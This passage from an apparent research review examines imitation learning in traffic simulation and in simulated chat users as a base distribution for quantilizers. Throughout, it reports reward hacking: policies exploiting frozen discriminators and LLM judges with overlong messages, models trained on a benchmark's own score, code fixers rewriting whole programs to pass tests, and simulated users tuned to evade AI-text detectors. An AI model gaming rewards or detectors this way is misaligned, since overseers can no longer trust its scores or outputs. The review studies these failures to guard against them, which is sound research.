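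| Model | Realism score | Closest run | Collision likelihood | Off-road likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.7814 | 1.39 | 0.9693 | 0.9501 |
| CAT-K | 0.7846 | 1.31 | 0.9702 | 0.9524 |
| RLFTSim | 0.7857 | 1.33 | – | – |
| SMART-R1 | 0.7858 | 1.29 | 0.9709 | 0.9554 |
| DecompGAIL | 0.7864 | 1.42 | – | – |

The two likelihood columns are parts of the realism score, not accident rates. They measure how well the simulated runs predict whether the recorded road users collided or left the road, so higher is better.

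All four methods improved on cloning, but the scores span only 0.005. In Ahmadi and colleagues' own tests the standard error was about 0.0003, so the order of the top three may be partly due to chance. CAT-K achieved more than half of the total improvement without reinforcement learning.

The gap between cloning and the other methods is much smaller here than in the highway experiments of 2017. SMART learned from several hundred thousand scenes instead of 90 minutes of traffic. It also makes only 16 decisions in eight seconds, whereas Kuefler and colleagues' policies made 100 in ten seconds. Committing to several steps at a time is a known way to reduce compounding error. But most tasks that people would give a quantilizer take much longer than eight seconds, which leaves more time for drift.

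### A good driver with bad neighbors

Adversarial imitation had a poor reputation in traffic simulation because its training was unstable with many cars. Guo and colleagues traced much of the instability to the discriminator's input, which includes the surroundings of the car being scored. In their example, a red car drives well while a nearby green car, controlled by the same policy, hits a yellow car. Human recordings almost never contain a crash, so the discriminator gives the red car a low reward, and training makes its good driving less likely.

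The problem grows quickly with traffic. A car with 5 neighbors has 5 interactions of its own, and there are 10 pairs among its neighbors. With 30 neighbors, the counts are 30 and 435. Most of what the discriminator can use to recognize a simulated scene then has little to do with the car it is scoring.

To test this, Guo and colleagues trained the standard discriminator with a car's 5 nearest neighbors, its 10 nearest, or all those within 60 meters. As the number of neighbors rose, the discriminator's average output fell, its variance increased, and the simulated driving got worse.

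DecompGAIL splits the discriminator's single judgment into separate ones. One part takes only the car and the map as input. Another takes the car and one neighbor at a time, with nearer neighbors weighted more heavily. When all neighbors within 60 meters were included, the discriminator's output stayed close to 0.5, the value for an exact match. Each car also receives a share of its neighbors' rewards, so that it doesn't improve its own reward by forcing other cars to drive strangely.

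On 880 validation scenes, the realism score rose from 0.7836 for the cloned model to 0.7889 for DecompGAIL, and the collision likelihood rose from 0.9667 to 0.9837. The realism score was 0.7801 without the map judgment, 0.7772 without the neighbor judgment, and 0.7819 when all neighbors had equal weight. All three are below the cloned model's score before any adversarial training, so an adversarial reward with the wrong inputs can make a base distribution less human than plain cloning does.

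The successful version also has a weakness. Its discriminator never receives two neighbors together as input, so it can't penalize behavior that looks normal with each neighbor separately but inhuman with both, such as braking gently for a car ahead while a truck is too close behind to stop. The doses in the painkiller example pose the same problem. The cloning loss may prevent some of this behavior, because the cloned policy takes all the neighbors into account.

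### Training on the benchmark's own score

SMART-R1 and RLFTSim get a higher realism score than SMART, but they were trained with reinforcement learning to raise that score. Their results are therefore weaker evidence of human-likeness than the same score would be for CAT-K or DecompGAIL, which were not trained on it, although Guo and colleagues did choose some of DecompGAIL's settings using it.

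Even raising the score was difficult. Pei and colleagues started from a CAT-K model that scored 0.7734 on their validation scenes and applied three standard reinforcement learning methods, using the score as the reward. All three lowered it, to 0.7611, 0.7682 and 0.7701. Pei and colleagues attribute the drops to unreliable estimates of how good each run was. Their own method reinforces the moves in runs that score above 0.77, roughly the model's average, and discourages the moves in runs that score lower. This raised the score to 0.7740.

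Pei and colleagues also had to keep the model close to its starting point, which they did by penalizing KL divergence from the original model. The score fell when the penalty was ten times weaker or ten times stronger. After the reinforcement learning, they ran another round of CAT-K training to bring the model back toward the recorded driving, and the score rose to 0.7746. A second round of CAT-K without reinforcement learning in between gave only 0.7730. They describe reinforcement learning as moving the policy toward the metric and supervised training as restoring the distribution of the recordings, so by their account, scoring well on the metric and matching the recordings are different goals.

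Another difficulty is that a group of 32 runs gets only one score. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore reward each run by how much the group's score would drop without it. They prove that this reward moves training in the right direction on average, and that its variance falls with the square of the number of runs. They trained for one pass through the data, with four runs per scene.

They compared this reward with several alternatives on the full validation set:

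| Reward for fine-tuning | Realism score | Closest run |
|---|---|---|
| None (cloned model) | 0.7804 | 1.302 |
| Staying close to the recording | 0.7801 | 1.320 |
| Avoiding collisions and leaving the road | 0.7786 | 1.346 |
| All of the above | 0.7803 | 1.331 |
| Contribution to the realism score | 0.7830 | 1.315 |

Penalties for collisions and for leaving the road made the simulated traffic less realistic by this measure, and most of the loss was in the features that depend on the map. Recorded road users sometimes leave the mapped road, for instance to enter a driveway, so a policy that avoids doing so may fit them worse. With the reward for staying close to the recording, the closest of the 32 runs ended up further from it than without the reward. Ahmadi and colleagues explain that such a reward can mislead because, once a simulated car has got into a dangerous situation that the recorded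 driver never faced, returning abruptly to the recorded path may be the wrong thing to do.

Ahmadi and colleagues call the realism score a proxy and suggest that the top models may have stopped improving partly because the score is inadequate. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that supports them. In one recording, a car slows down, probably for an obstruction that the recording vehicle's sensors could not see, and disappears from the data after about four seconds. In the simulation, nothing is in the car's way, but CAT-K still makes it slow down and finally stop in the middle of the road. Another simulator keeps the car moving at a nearly constant speed, as most people would. The realism score for the scene is nevertheless higher for CAT-K (0.6120) than for the other simulator (0.5103).

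This example also shows that recordings can omit why a driver acted, since the data contain the braking but not the reason for it. A clone can learn from this that people sometimes stop for no reason, and training it on a score that compares its runs with the same recording reinforces that mistake.

### Counting every moving car

The benchmark scores only selected road users, mainly those that the sensors tracked for long enough. Wang and colleagues ran a second test that counted collisions and other failures among all moving road users. They left out stationary vehicles because errors in the recorded positions can make parked cars appear to overlap. The test included R1Sim, a simulator trained by reinforcement learning on hand-written rewards, but not DecompGAIL, SMART-R1 or RLFTSim.

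| | Road users that collide | Scenes with a collision | Road users that leave the road | Scenes with a signal violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 0.56% | 5.2% | 1.59% | 20.7% |
| SMART | 3.13% | 15.1% | 2.52% | 38.8% |
| CAT-K | 3.41% | 15.7% | 2.54% | 36.5% |
| R1Sim | 3.36% | 15.5% | 2.23% | 36.6% |
| CAT-K with CRAFT | 2.46% | 10.8% | 2.26% | 26.6% |

Signal violations include standing still at a green light, which explains why even the recordings contain so many.

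When stationary vehicles are excluded, neither CAT-K nor R1Sim collided less often than SMART, the cloned model. The benchmark's own count includes them, and by that count CAT-K had a collision rate of 4.7% against 5.5% for SMART. The apparent reduction in collisions from training a model on its own runs therefore depends on whether stationary vehicles are counted. R1Sim did leave the road less often than SMART.

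The comparison with recorded traffic matters more for a quantilizer. Real crashes happen in far fewer than 5% of eight-second scenes, so most of the recorded "collisions" must be measurement errors. SMART's traffic has a collision in about ten percentage points more scenes than the recordings. If we treat those extra scenes as inhuman behavior, m is about 0.10 in the notation of the painkiller section. In the worst case, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that ranks whole scenes could then choose only scenes with a collision, which could happen if its score rewarded getting through junctions quickly and ignored crashes. The worst case would be just as bad with CAT-K or R1Sim as the base.

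Wang and colleagues developed CRAFT, the method in the last row. They ran CAT-K 32 times on each of 15,000 scenes and used rules to label every failure, such as a collision, an unexplained stop or driving on the wrong side. They then trained a second network to predict these labels. During simulation, this network rates 32 candidate moves for each car, and CRAFT shifts probability toward the better ones before drawing a move, without changing the base model. Collisions per scene fell by 31%, but the realism score also fell, from 0.7647 to 0.7189. Wang and colleagues attribute this drop to the benchmark giving higher scores to runs that resemble the recording.

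### Lost variety

Wang and colleagues' results suggest another explanation for the lower score, that CRAFT's runs were too similar to one another. CAT-K's 32 runs were 3.88 meters from the recorded path on average and the closest was 1.99 meters away, so the runs spread out and one of them usually came fairly near. With CRAFT the average improved to 3.55 meters, but the closest run was 3.34 meters away, barely better than the average, so the runs must have been nearly alike.

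CRAFT is close to a quantilizer that selects one move at a time. It multiplies the probability of each candidate by up to e², or about 7.4, and rescales, so no candidate becomes more than 7.4 times as likely as it was in the pool. This limits a single move about as tightly as a quantilizer with q = 0.135 does. But a car makes 16 moves in eight seconds, so the limit for a whole run is 7.4¹⁶, or nearly 10¹⁴. Together, these mild filters can nearly eliminate most of the ways a person might have driven.

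Occupancy matching can lose variety during training, before any quantilizer selects from the resulting policy. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe an experiment on a simulated oval track in which the demonstrators were rule-based programs with four driving styles: aggressive, passive, speeding and tailgating. GAIL had to continue from the end of a demonstration in the same style. It did so for about ten seconds, then drifted toward an average driver. A cloned policy that first inferred the style from a short stretch of driving kept to the right speed, but it went off the road because it had not been trained in a simulator. A version of GAIL that also inferred the style had the lowest errors over most of each 30-second run.

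The drift toward an average driver is worse for a quantilizer than losing one of the styles. Losing a style raises the limit on harm only slightly, but an average of a tailgater and a speeder may match no real driver, in which case the recordings contain no information about how safe it is.

On the Waymo benchmark, the evidence of lost variety is more mixed. DecompGAIL's closest run was 1.42 meters from the recording, compared with 1.39 for the cloned model's. Guo and colleagues attribute this to their method matching the distributions of features rather than the distance to one recorded path, but having fewer distinct runs would have the same effect. Ahmadi and colleagues compared RLFTSim directly with the model it started from and found that RLFTSim's closest run was also slightly further away. SMART-R1 and CAT-K had closer runs than SMART, and both finish with supervised training that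 steers the car toward the recorded path.

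## Simulated chat users trained to pass as human

Developers test chat assistants on simulated users. A language model writes the user's messages, and the assistant replies. The developer gives the simulated user a task, such as planning a cybersecurity workshop, and the simulated user has to bring it up over several messages the way a person would.

The easiest way to simulate a chat user is to ask an existing assistant to act as one. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) found that assistants in this role keep to the task but write unusually polished messages and reveal too much early on. Real users expressed 56% of their task in the first message, while two assistants playing users expressed 70% to 77%. A detector trained to recognize OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol in this role gave that model's conversations, on average, a 0.3% probability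 of being real.

Researchers train language models on recorded chats to make simulated users more human-like. Behavioral cloning fine-tunes a model to predict the user's messages instead of the assistant's. Adversarial training adds reinforcement learning, which rewards messages that pass as human.

### Text as a sequence of decisions

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the theory of imitation to text. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). Training a model to predict the next token of human text is therefore behavioral cloning with access to the full history.

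Only one path leads to each state, because the state contains the whole text. A policy that matched human occupancy exactly would therefore also produce every complete text with the same probability as humans do, so the mistake in the painkiller example can't occur unless the training method leaves out part of the text.

Wulfmeier and colleagues compared cloning with GAIL and with IQLearn, a form of inverse reinforcement learning that needs no discriminator. Their version of IQLearn minimizes, over the recorded text,

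−log π(a|s) + λ · ( v(s) + log π(a|s) − γ · v(s′) )²

The first term is the ordinary cloning loss. In the second, v estimates the value of continuing from a given state, s′ is the state after the next token, and γ discounts later tokens. This term ties the probability of each token to the values of the states before and after it, so later text influences the choice of earlier tokens. With λ = 0 the method is plain cloning. Training uses only recorded text, with no trial and error.

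They tested the methods on small language models, with tasks that included summarizing news articles and solving school math problems. Inverse reinforcement learning gave small gains in quality over cloning. IQLearn's outputs were also clearly more varied, as measured by how much they overlapped with one another. That measure doesn't compare them with human text, so the greater variety may or may not be closer to that of human writing.

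GAIL was much harder to use. With one family of models it had to start from a cloned model, and with another Wulfmeier and colleagues found it very difficult to stabilize. A text policy decides when to stop, so it can directly exploit the bias of GAIL's rewards toward long or short runs. Without a cloning loss, GAIL often wrote to the maximum length and its summaries got worse.

Training on the model's own text, which lets occupancy matching correct drift, barely improved IQLearn's accuracy on math problems, although it made the output more varied. Wulfmeier and colleagues explain this with a toy problem in which the agent's moves sometimes go wrong. Training on its own runs raised the agent's success rate by over 11% when it could return from a mistake, but the difference was much smaller and within the margin of error when it could not. Text is more like the second case, because a model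 can't erase a wrong token. Recovery is easier in a chat, since a user can correct a misunderstanding in the next message.

### Training UserLM-2.0

UserLM-2.0, a simulated user that Gul and colleagues released in October 2026, was trained first by cloning and then adversarially. They kept 199,249 conversations with at least two user messages from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with a chatbot. Another language model wrote a short description of each user's task. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on the user messages in most of these conversations. In this cloning stage, each message follows a real history, so the model never practices on a conversation that it has steered itself.

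Reinforcement learning supplies that practice. The cloned model chats with an assistant about 10,000 further tasks, writing up to six messages per conversation, and receives one reward for the whole conversation:

reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

- Quality is 0 if the simulated user copies its instructions, repeats an earlier message or starts writing the assistant's part, and 1 otherwise.
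- Coverage is the share of the task's sub-goals that the user's messages express, according to a language model acting as judge.
- Naturalness is 1 if a discriminator gives the conversation more than a 50% chance of being real, and 0 otherwise.
- Termination is 0.2 for ending the conversation once the messages have expressed every sub-goal, −0.2 for ending it too soon, and 0 for never ending it.

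Each component can be gamed. For example, a simulated user could get full coverage by pasting the entire task into its first message, so Gul and colleagues give it a vaguer description of the task than the one the coverage judge uses.

The discriminator is a small language model whose input is the task and all the user's messages. Gul and colleagues left out the assistant's messages because the simulated assistant wrote differently from the recorded one, which made simulated conversations perfectly recognizable. Traffic researchers had a similar problem with discriminators that gave a good driver a low score because nearby cars crashed.

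Because the discriminator doesn't see the assistant's messages, it can't penalize a simulated user for thanking the assistant for solving the problem when the assistant's answer was wrong. The thanks is an ordinary message, and only the combination is strange, as with the two painkillers. The cloned model learned from both sides of the conversation, which may prevent some of these mistakes.

Every 25 steps of reinforcement learning, Gul and colleagues retrain the discriminator on a balanced mix of real and simulated conversations. Half of the training data comes from the latest 25 steps and half from earlier ones, so that old tricks don't start working again. The full run has 156 steps, enough for six retrainings.

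### What happens when the discriminator is fixed

In early experiments, Gul and colleagues trained the discriminator once and then left it unchanged. Within 75 steps, the simulated user earned the maximum naturalness reward by writing much longer messages and taking fewer turns, which made it less like a real user.

A likely reason is that a discriminator, like a cloned policy, is reliable only near its training data. This one had learned to separate real conversations from the cloned model's, with few examples of a simulated user writing at great length. Reinforcement learning moved toward such conversations, which the discriminator had never learned to reject. Retraining adds them to the discriminator's data.

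Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found the same thing when they trained small models to imitate the replies of OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat. With a frozen discriminator, the imitator began to exploit the reward after about 300 steps, writing replies of up to 1,300 tokens. When they updated the discriminator alongside the imitator, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. The experiment provides little evidence about human-likeness because the demonstrator was a model, but it isolates the effect of freezing the discriminator.

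A language model prompted to act as judge also stays fixed while another model trains against it. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model to predict the next line in everyday conversations. One reward came from a judge that scored each prediction against the real line on similarity in meaning and on completeness. The judge's scores rose throughout training while the predictions became verbose and overly accommodating. In a blind comparison of 100 samples, two people never preferred the predictions to the real lines.

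Cloning did far better in that comparison, winning 47.25% of the time, where 50% would mean that people had no preference. Another model won 49.75%, though with only 100 samples the difference between the two models could be chance. The second model wrote out some reasoning before each line, and reinforcement learning rewarded reasoning that made the real line more probable. This reward is hard to game because it depends on what a person said. So reinforcement learning alone is not enough to cause the problem, which depends on whether the reward can rise while the imitation gets worse.

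Gul and colleagues also tried prompted judges. One rated each conversation for naturalness, and another tried to pick out the real conversation from a pair. The second judge was right 71% of the time on the examples used to choose its prompt. Simulated users trained on rewards from these judges wrote as many as 400 words per message.

### Easier to spot, but better at passing

Gul and colleagues measured human-likeness with three detectors. They trained the first separately against each simulated user, so it specializes in that model's habits, and the second, a general detector, on conversations from all of them. The third, Pangram, is a commercial detector of AI-written text. The first two columns below give the average probability, in percent, that a conversation is real, and the last gives the percentage of text that Pangram classes as human.

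| Simulated user | Detector trained against it | General detector | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned model | 25.3 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| UserLM-2.0, all rewards | 9.4 | 36.1 | 59.2 |
| Without coverage and termination rewards | 2.7 | 15.3 | 78.8 |
| Without naturalness reward | 6.6 | 21.0 | 34.4 |
| Fixed discriminator | 0.8 | 3.2 | 10.1 |
| Real users | 96.4 | 84.3 | 85.1 |

A perfect copy would score 50 in the first column, not 96.4, because a detector trained against it could only guess. The cloned model comes closest to 50, but UserLM-2.0 does better than it on Pangram. The version without coverage and termination rewards does better still on Pangram, even though a detector trained against it can nearly always recognize it.

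This happens partly because the discriminator and the simulated user are trained in turns. Gul and colleagues ran each saved discriminator on conversations from every stage of training, and found that the simulated user generally passed with earlier discriminators but not with later ones. Training a new detector against the finished model is like retraining the discriminator once more, and the model has not been trained against the result. Reinforcement learning also favors whatever passes, which can leave regular patterns that a new detector quickly learns to detect.

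Pangram was trained to distinguish human writing from AI assistants' writing, not to recognize WildChat's users in particular. A simulated user can therefore score well by sounding less like an assistant, without sounding more like WildChat's users. The cloned model sometimes slips into the assistant's role, which the quality reward discourages, and fewer slips alone might raise the Pangram score.

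The other rewards also changed UserLM-2.0's behavior, so the table doesn't show that the naturalness reward made it easier to spot than the cloned model. For example, about 12% of real conversations fail the quality check, so a policy that always passes it is unlike people. The fairest test of the naturalness reward is to compare UserLM-2.0 with the version trained on all the other rewards, and UserLM-2.0 scores higher on all three detectors. The naturalness reward seems to have undone part of the damage from the task rewards, though not enough to match cloning on the detector trained against UserLM-2.0. The fixed discriminator was worse than having no naturalness reward.

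The version trained without the coverage and termination rewards is closest to pure adversarial imitation, but it still had the quality reward. Only 30% of its conversations ended properly, compared with 83% for UserLM-2.0. Running on to the message limit may make a conversation easy for Gul and colleagues' trained detectors to identify. Pangram wouldn't have this signal, because its input omits the marker that ends a conversation and usually stops soon after the first 100 words. Gul and colleagues reported no run with only the naturalness reward, so the effect of adversarial training alone is unknown.

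For a quantilizer, the detector trained against each model is the most useful of the three, because its output measures how overrepresented a conversation is. If its probabilities are accurate, a conversation with a 1% chance of being real is 99 times as common among simulated users as among real ones. UserLM-2.0's conversations average a 9.4% chance of being real, so at most 18.8% of them can score 50% or more, and at least 81% are more common in the model than among people. The same calculation gives at least 49% for the cloned model. Many of the differences may be harmless, such as wordiness, and a detector's score doesn't separate those from the ones that matter for safety.

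### Conduct over a whole conversation

The cloned model did drift. The detector trained against it gave its conversations a 45% chance of being real on tasks with one sub-goal, almost as high as for a perfect copy, but only 10% on tasks with seven. Tasks with more sub-goals usually take longer conversations, which give the model more chances to go wrong but also give the detector more text to judge. UserLM-2.0's score fell from 23% to 5% over the same range, so training on its own conversations did not make long ones harder to recognize.

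That training did improve how the simulated user conducts a conversation. The cloned model expressed no part of the task in 18.6% of its messages, compared with 6.9% for real users and 4.3% for UserLM-2.0. UserLM-2.0 also repeated itself about as often as people do. But its wording became slightly less human. Real users used a median of 34 words per sub-goal, compared with 54 for the cloned model and 59 for UserLM-2.0.

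Gul and colleagues call a conversation valid if it meets the quality standard, ends properly, covers at least 80% of the task and scores at least 50% on any one of the three detectors. The detector requirement is lenient because a conversation that passes only Pangram still counts. Of UserLM-2.0's conversations, 46.2% were valid, compared with 27.8% for the cloned model and 80.2% for real users. UserLM-2.0 is the better tool for testing assistants, but most of its advantage comes from staying on task, and a base distribution should stay on task only as often as people do.

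### Turing-RL and replies that beat the real ones

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a model to write a particular person's next message in chats with AI assistants and in Reddit discussions. The model, Qwen3-8B, gets some of the person's earlier conversations, a short summary of their habits and the current conversation. It learns first by cloning, then by a reinforcement learning method they call Turing-RL, after Alan Turing's test of whether a judge can tell a machine from a person.

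The judge is a much larger language model. It gets the person's history and two replies, one real and one simulated, and scores from 1 to 7 how likely the simulated reply is to be the real one. A score of 4 means that it can't tell. The reward is

(min(score, 5) − 1) / 6

A score of 4 earns 0.5, and any score of 5 or more earns 0.67. Wang and colleagues added this cap because a reply that seems far "more human" than a real person's probably comes from exploiting the judge, as happened in their preliminary experiments. The cap still leaves a small incentive to seem more human than a real person, since a perfect copy would average 4 and the reward rises between 4 and 5.

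Turing-RL also penalized replies whose length was too far from that of the real reply. In chats, the penalty applied only outside 60% to 140% of the real length. This blocks the exploit that ruined several of the other simulated users, and it may help explain why a fixed judge worked here but failed for Gul and colleagues. Turing-RL's judge was also a far bigger model and could compare replies with the person's history.

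Wang and colleagues then recruited 360 people to pick the real reply from pairs containing one real and one simulated reply. Each figure below is the share of 600 judgments in which people picked the simulated reply, with a margin of error of about 0.05.

| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | .49 | .41 |
| Reward for similarity to the real reply | .50 | .52 |
| Turing-RL | .57 | .50 |

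On Reddit, Turing-RL reached the even split between imitation and real text that a perfect copy would get, while cloning fell well short. On chats, cloning reached an even split, but people chose Turing-RL's replies over the real ones 57% of the time. A base distribution should be only as convincing as real people, so exceeding an even split is a flaw here, though it would be a success if the goal were to convince people.

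Losing variety can make a simulated user seem more human than real people do. Suppose people change the subject in one reply out of five, and raters take a change of subject as a sign of a machine. A simulated user that never changes the subject wins every comparison in which the real person does, and half of the rest, for a win rate of 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, even though it lacks a fifth of human behavior. Wang and colleagues give one chat example that fits this pattern, in which the real user moved to a new topic and every model's reply stuck to the previous answer. One example can't show how common this is. Losing variety is also the less dangerous mistake for a quantilizer.

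An even split is also weak evidence of a match, because the raters were not very good at the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, was at least as accurate as the raters' majority vote in most conditions. Raters took about 43% longer per question on Reddit than on chats, and Wang and colleagues consider the Reddit results less conclusive.

The experiment tests only single replies to real conversations. The model never has to continue from its own earlier messages, so errors that build up over a conversation would not appear. Turing-RL's advantage over cloning on Reddit must therefore come from something other than correcting drift across turns.

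### Measuring variety directly

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, compared the range of a model's outputs with the human range. For story writing, they had a language model label 200 stories from each source on 15 features, such as genre, tone and pacing. They measured how much the labels varied and how far their distribution was from that of the human stories.

Training a model with reinforcement learning to win comparisons with human stories made its stories less varied and less like people's. When the only reward came from a discriminator updated alongside the model, the stories kept their human features but won few comparisons. Damani and colleagues got the best balance by multiplying the two rewards. They point out that a discriminator can detect any feature that appears suspiciously often, so training against it discourages the model from collapsing into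 a few templates.

Chi and colleagues' toy experiment supports the opposite conclusion. The demonstrator's distribution over ten possible outputs had several peaks, but the imitator's could have only one. Cloning spread the imitator's probability over all the outputs, whereas adversarial training concentrated it on the peaks within reach. Adversarial training lost variety, but cloning put probability on outputs that the demonstrator rarely produced, and a quantilizer can multiply that probability. The methods differed because the imitator was too simple to copy its demonstrator. Large language models are much more flexible, though they can still fall short in long conversations.

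In a second task, Damani and colleagues trained models to fix bugs in short programs, using 22,000 examples of human fixes. Models trained by reinforcement learning to pass the programs' tests rewrote the programs from scratch, even though the instructions asked for small changes. Models trained by cloning or with the discriminator alone made small, human-like edits but struggled to fix more bugs. Adversarial training therefore had no clear advantage over cloning as a source of human-like fixes.

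Multiplying the discriminator's output by the test result raised the share of correct fixes from 50% to 65% and kept the edits small. A quantilizer could select fixes in a similar way without this training, by drawing several from a cloned model and keeping one that passes the tests. With ten draws, no fix could be more than ten times as likely as under the cloned model. Reinforcement learning with the combined reward has no such limit.

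## Matching visited states with less reinforcement learning

In the chat experiments, reinforcement learning found messages that earned a high reward but that few real users would write. Occupancy matching corrects drift by having the policy practice in an environment, but the practice doesn't have to include searching for whatever scores highest. Researchers have tried to reduce this search mainly because it takes a lot of computation. The usual algorithm has an outer loop that adjusts the reward and an inner loop that optimizes the policy for it, and the inner loop can make the method "prohibitively slow", according to *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor Critic Stabilization* (2025).

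Searching over consequences can turn up behavior that no person would produce, which gives a quantilizer's designer another reason to want less search. Four kinds of method reduce the search by different amounts. All of them copy people who have goals, so a faithful copy will still look purposeful, and none guarantees that the finished policy has no goal of its own.

### A discriminator that contains the next policy

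Barde, Pineau and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting*, removed the reinforcement learning step completely. In GAIL, the discriminator is a separate network that supplies a reward. Their method, ASAF, builds the discriminator out of two policies. One is the current policy, π_G, which produced the latest runs. The other, π̃, is the policy that training adjusts. For a trajectory τ, the discriminator's output is

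D(τ) = P_π̃(τ) / ( P_π̃(τ) + P_πG(τ) )

The best possible discriminator has the same form, but with the demonstrator in place of π̃.

The probability of a trajectory is a product of the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each next state. Only the action probabilities differ between the two policies, so everything else cancels:

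D(τ) = q̃(τ) / ( q̃(τ) + q_G(τ) )

Here q̃ and q_G are the products of the probabilities that π̃ and π_G give to the actions along the trajectory. Suppose a trajectory has two actions. If π̃ gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 and π_G gives each 0.5, then D = 0.72/(0.72 + 0.25), or about 0.74. If the wind made this trajectory's next state only 30% likely, including that probability would multiply both products by 0.3, and D would still be 0.74.

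Training the discriminator means adjusting π̃, because D has no other free parameters. D is the best possible discriminator when π̃ gives every trajectory the same probability as the demonstrator does, so a perfectly trained discriminator contains a perfect imitator. In practice, each round trains it only partway:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Adjust π̃ so that D better separates these trajectories from the demonstrator's.
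3. Make π̃ the current policy.

ASAF has no reward to maximize, so it doesn't search over consequences. It raises the probability of recorded trajectories and lowers the probability of the policy's own, so it resembles cloning with counterexamples. It still needs an environment because each round uses fresh runs, either 10 to 25 complete runs for the basic version or about 2,000 steps for a version that works on shorter pieces of trajectories.

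ASAF's drawback is that it gives the policy little reason to recover from a mistake. Suppose the imitation cyclist drifts toward the water in two runs, then steers back in one and falls in during the other. If no recording contains anything like either run, the best discriminator gives both a value of zero, so training makes both less likely. GAIL would reward the cyclist that steered back for every ordinary step after it returned to the path. Barde and colleagues say that the single-step version of ASAF doesn't suffer from compounding error because it trains on its own runs as well as the demonstrator's. That seems too strong, because ASAF can teach a policy not to drift but can't teach it how to get back.

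On the painkiller problem, ASAF needs only one of the two changes that GAIL needs. Its discriminator is made of policies, so giving the policy access to the first dose gives the discriminator access too.

Given ten demonstrations on simple simulated control problems, the method reached the demonstrator's score and stayed there, while the scores of GAIL, AIRL and a third method sometimes collapsed during training. On simulated robots with runs of up to 1,000 steps, the whole-trajectory version struggled, but versions that split the runs into pieces did well. Those versions assume that the policy already visits each state as often as the demonstrator does, which is false until training has succeeded.

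In Pommerman, a game in which players eliminate each other with bombs, all versions of ASAF beat GAIL and AIRL, but so did plain cloning.

In another test, Barde and colleagues took demonstrations from an agent controlling the four-legged Ant robot at five stages of its training, with scores from about 1,000 to 5,000. The single-step version of their method learned policies that scored close to whichever demonstrator they copied, including the weak ones. A quantilizer's base distribution should likewise copy mediocre behavior as faithfully as good behavior. This result is better evidence of imitation than a high score, although similar scores don't prove that the movements matched.

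The cancellation is also useful when the base distribution came from another method. A developer who improves a cloned policy with reinforcement learning can compute how much more likely any run has become by dividing the product of its action probabilities under the new policy by the product under the clone. Rejecting runs that became, for example, more than ten times as likely would remove much of the behavior that reinforcement learning added. It would not remove inhuman behavior that was already common in the clone.

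### Starting from states in the demonstrations

A less drastic approach keeps the reinforcement learning search but makes each problem short. Swamy and three colleagues first published it in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023), and he also describes it in his thesis. In the worst case, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning needs on the order of |A|ᵀ interactions with the environment, as in the TREE problem. But the demonstrations show which states a good run passes through, so the learner can start its runs from those states.

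One of their algorithms works backward from the last step. It places the learner in a state that the demonstrator reached at that step and learns what to do there. It then places the learner in a state from the second-to-last step, has it try a random action, and lets the policy it has just learned finish the run. It continues this way to the first step. In TREE, the learner therefore chooses between branches at one point on the demonstrator's path at a time.

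The number of interactions is of order T⁴|A|²/ε², ignoring a logarithmic factor, where ε is the average error on these local problems. For 100 steps, two actions and ε = 0.001, that is about 4 × 10¹⁴ interactions, compared with 10³⁰ paths. The saving depends on a long horizon, because a 20-step task has only a million paths, and trying them all would take fewer interactions than the formula gives.

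The drawback is a worst-case imitation gap of order εT², the same rate as for cloning. The learner practices from the demonstrator's states, so a low error there doesn't rule out an early mistake that leads to other states. Swamy proves that the gap can be this large.

Practice still gives the method an advantage over cloning, because it reveals the learner's own later mistakes. In Swamy's example, the demonstrator always stays in the middle of three rows, and the learner loses points only in the bottom row. Suppose T = 100 and the learner's policy for the second step moves down with probability 0.1, while its later policies go straight. A clone goes straight at the first step, as the demonstrator does, and loses 9.9 points on average. With the backward algorithm, the learner moves up first, so a slip at the second step only returns it to the middle row and it loses no points.

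The learner matches the demonstrator's reward, but it does so by starting every run with a move the demonstrator never makes, which is worrying for a quantilizer. Nine runs in ten then stay in the top row. The learner can do this because the reward treats the top and middle rows alike. If the discriminator could also penalize the top row, going straight would be the better match. Starting from demonstrated states therefore shortens the search over consequences but does not remove it, and the result still depends on which states the learned reward can distinguish.

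Swamy and his coauthors also tested a compromise named FILTER, which starts some runs from demonstrated states and the rest from the task's usual starting point. They gave each method 25 demonstrations from trained agents. Cloning would have matched the demonstrators on the simulated robots, so they made those tasks harder by sometimes replacing the policy's action with a random one. FILTER beat both cloning and moment matching without resets on four of five tasks. On the walking robots, starting half the runs from demonstrated states worked best. In a large maze, starting every run from a demonstrated state worked better.

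Resets require an environment that can start in any state. Most simulators can, but *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls resets impractical for many real-world uses, such as robotics. Resets are easy for text, because a simulated user can continue from the middle of any recorded conversation.

Demonstrated states may also be the wrong places to start if the policy can't copy the demonstrator exactly, which is normal when the demonstrators are people. A simple policy may never reach the states that a skilled person reaches, so practice there is wasted. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) proves that the learner does better with a broader set of starting states, covering where the best achievable policy goes. In its experiments, starting states from outside the demonstrations also worked better. Using them improves the policy's performance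 but moves training further from what people did.

### Training on recorded and new data together

*Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) reduces the search without resets. Its method trains the learner's value function, which estimates the reward that will follow each action, on a mixture of the policy's own runs and the demonstrations. The learner then discovers that the demonstrated route earns a reward without having to find that route by chance.

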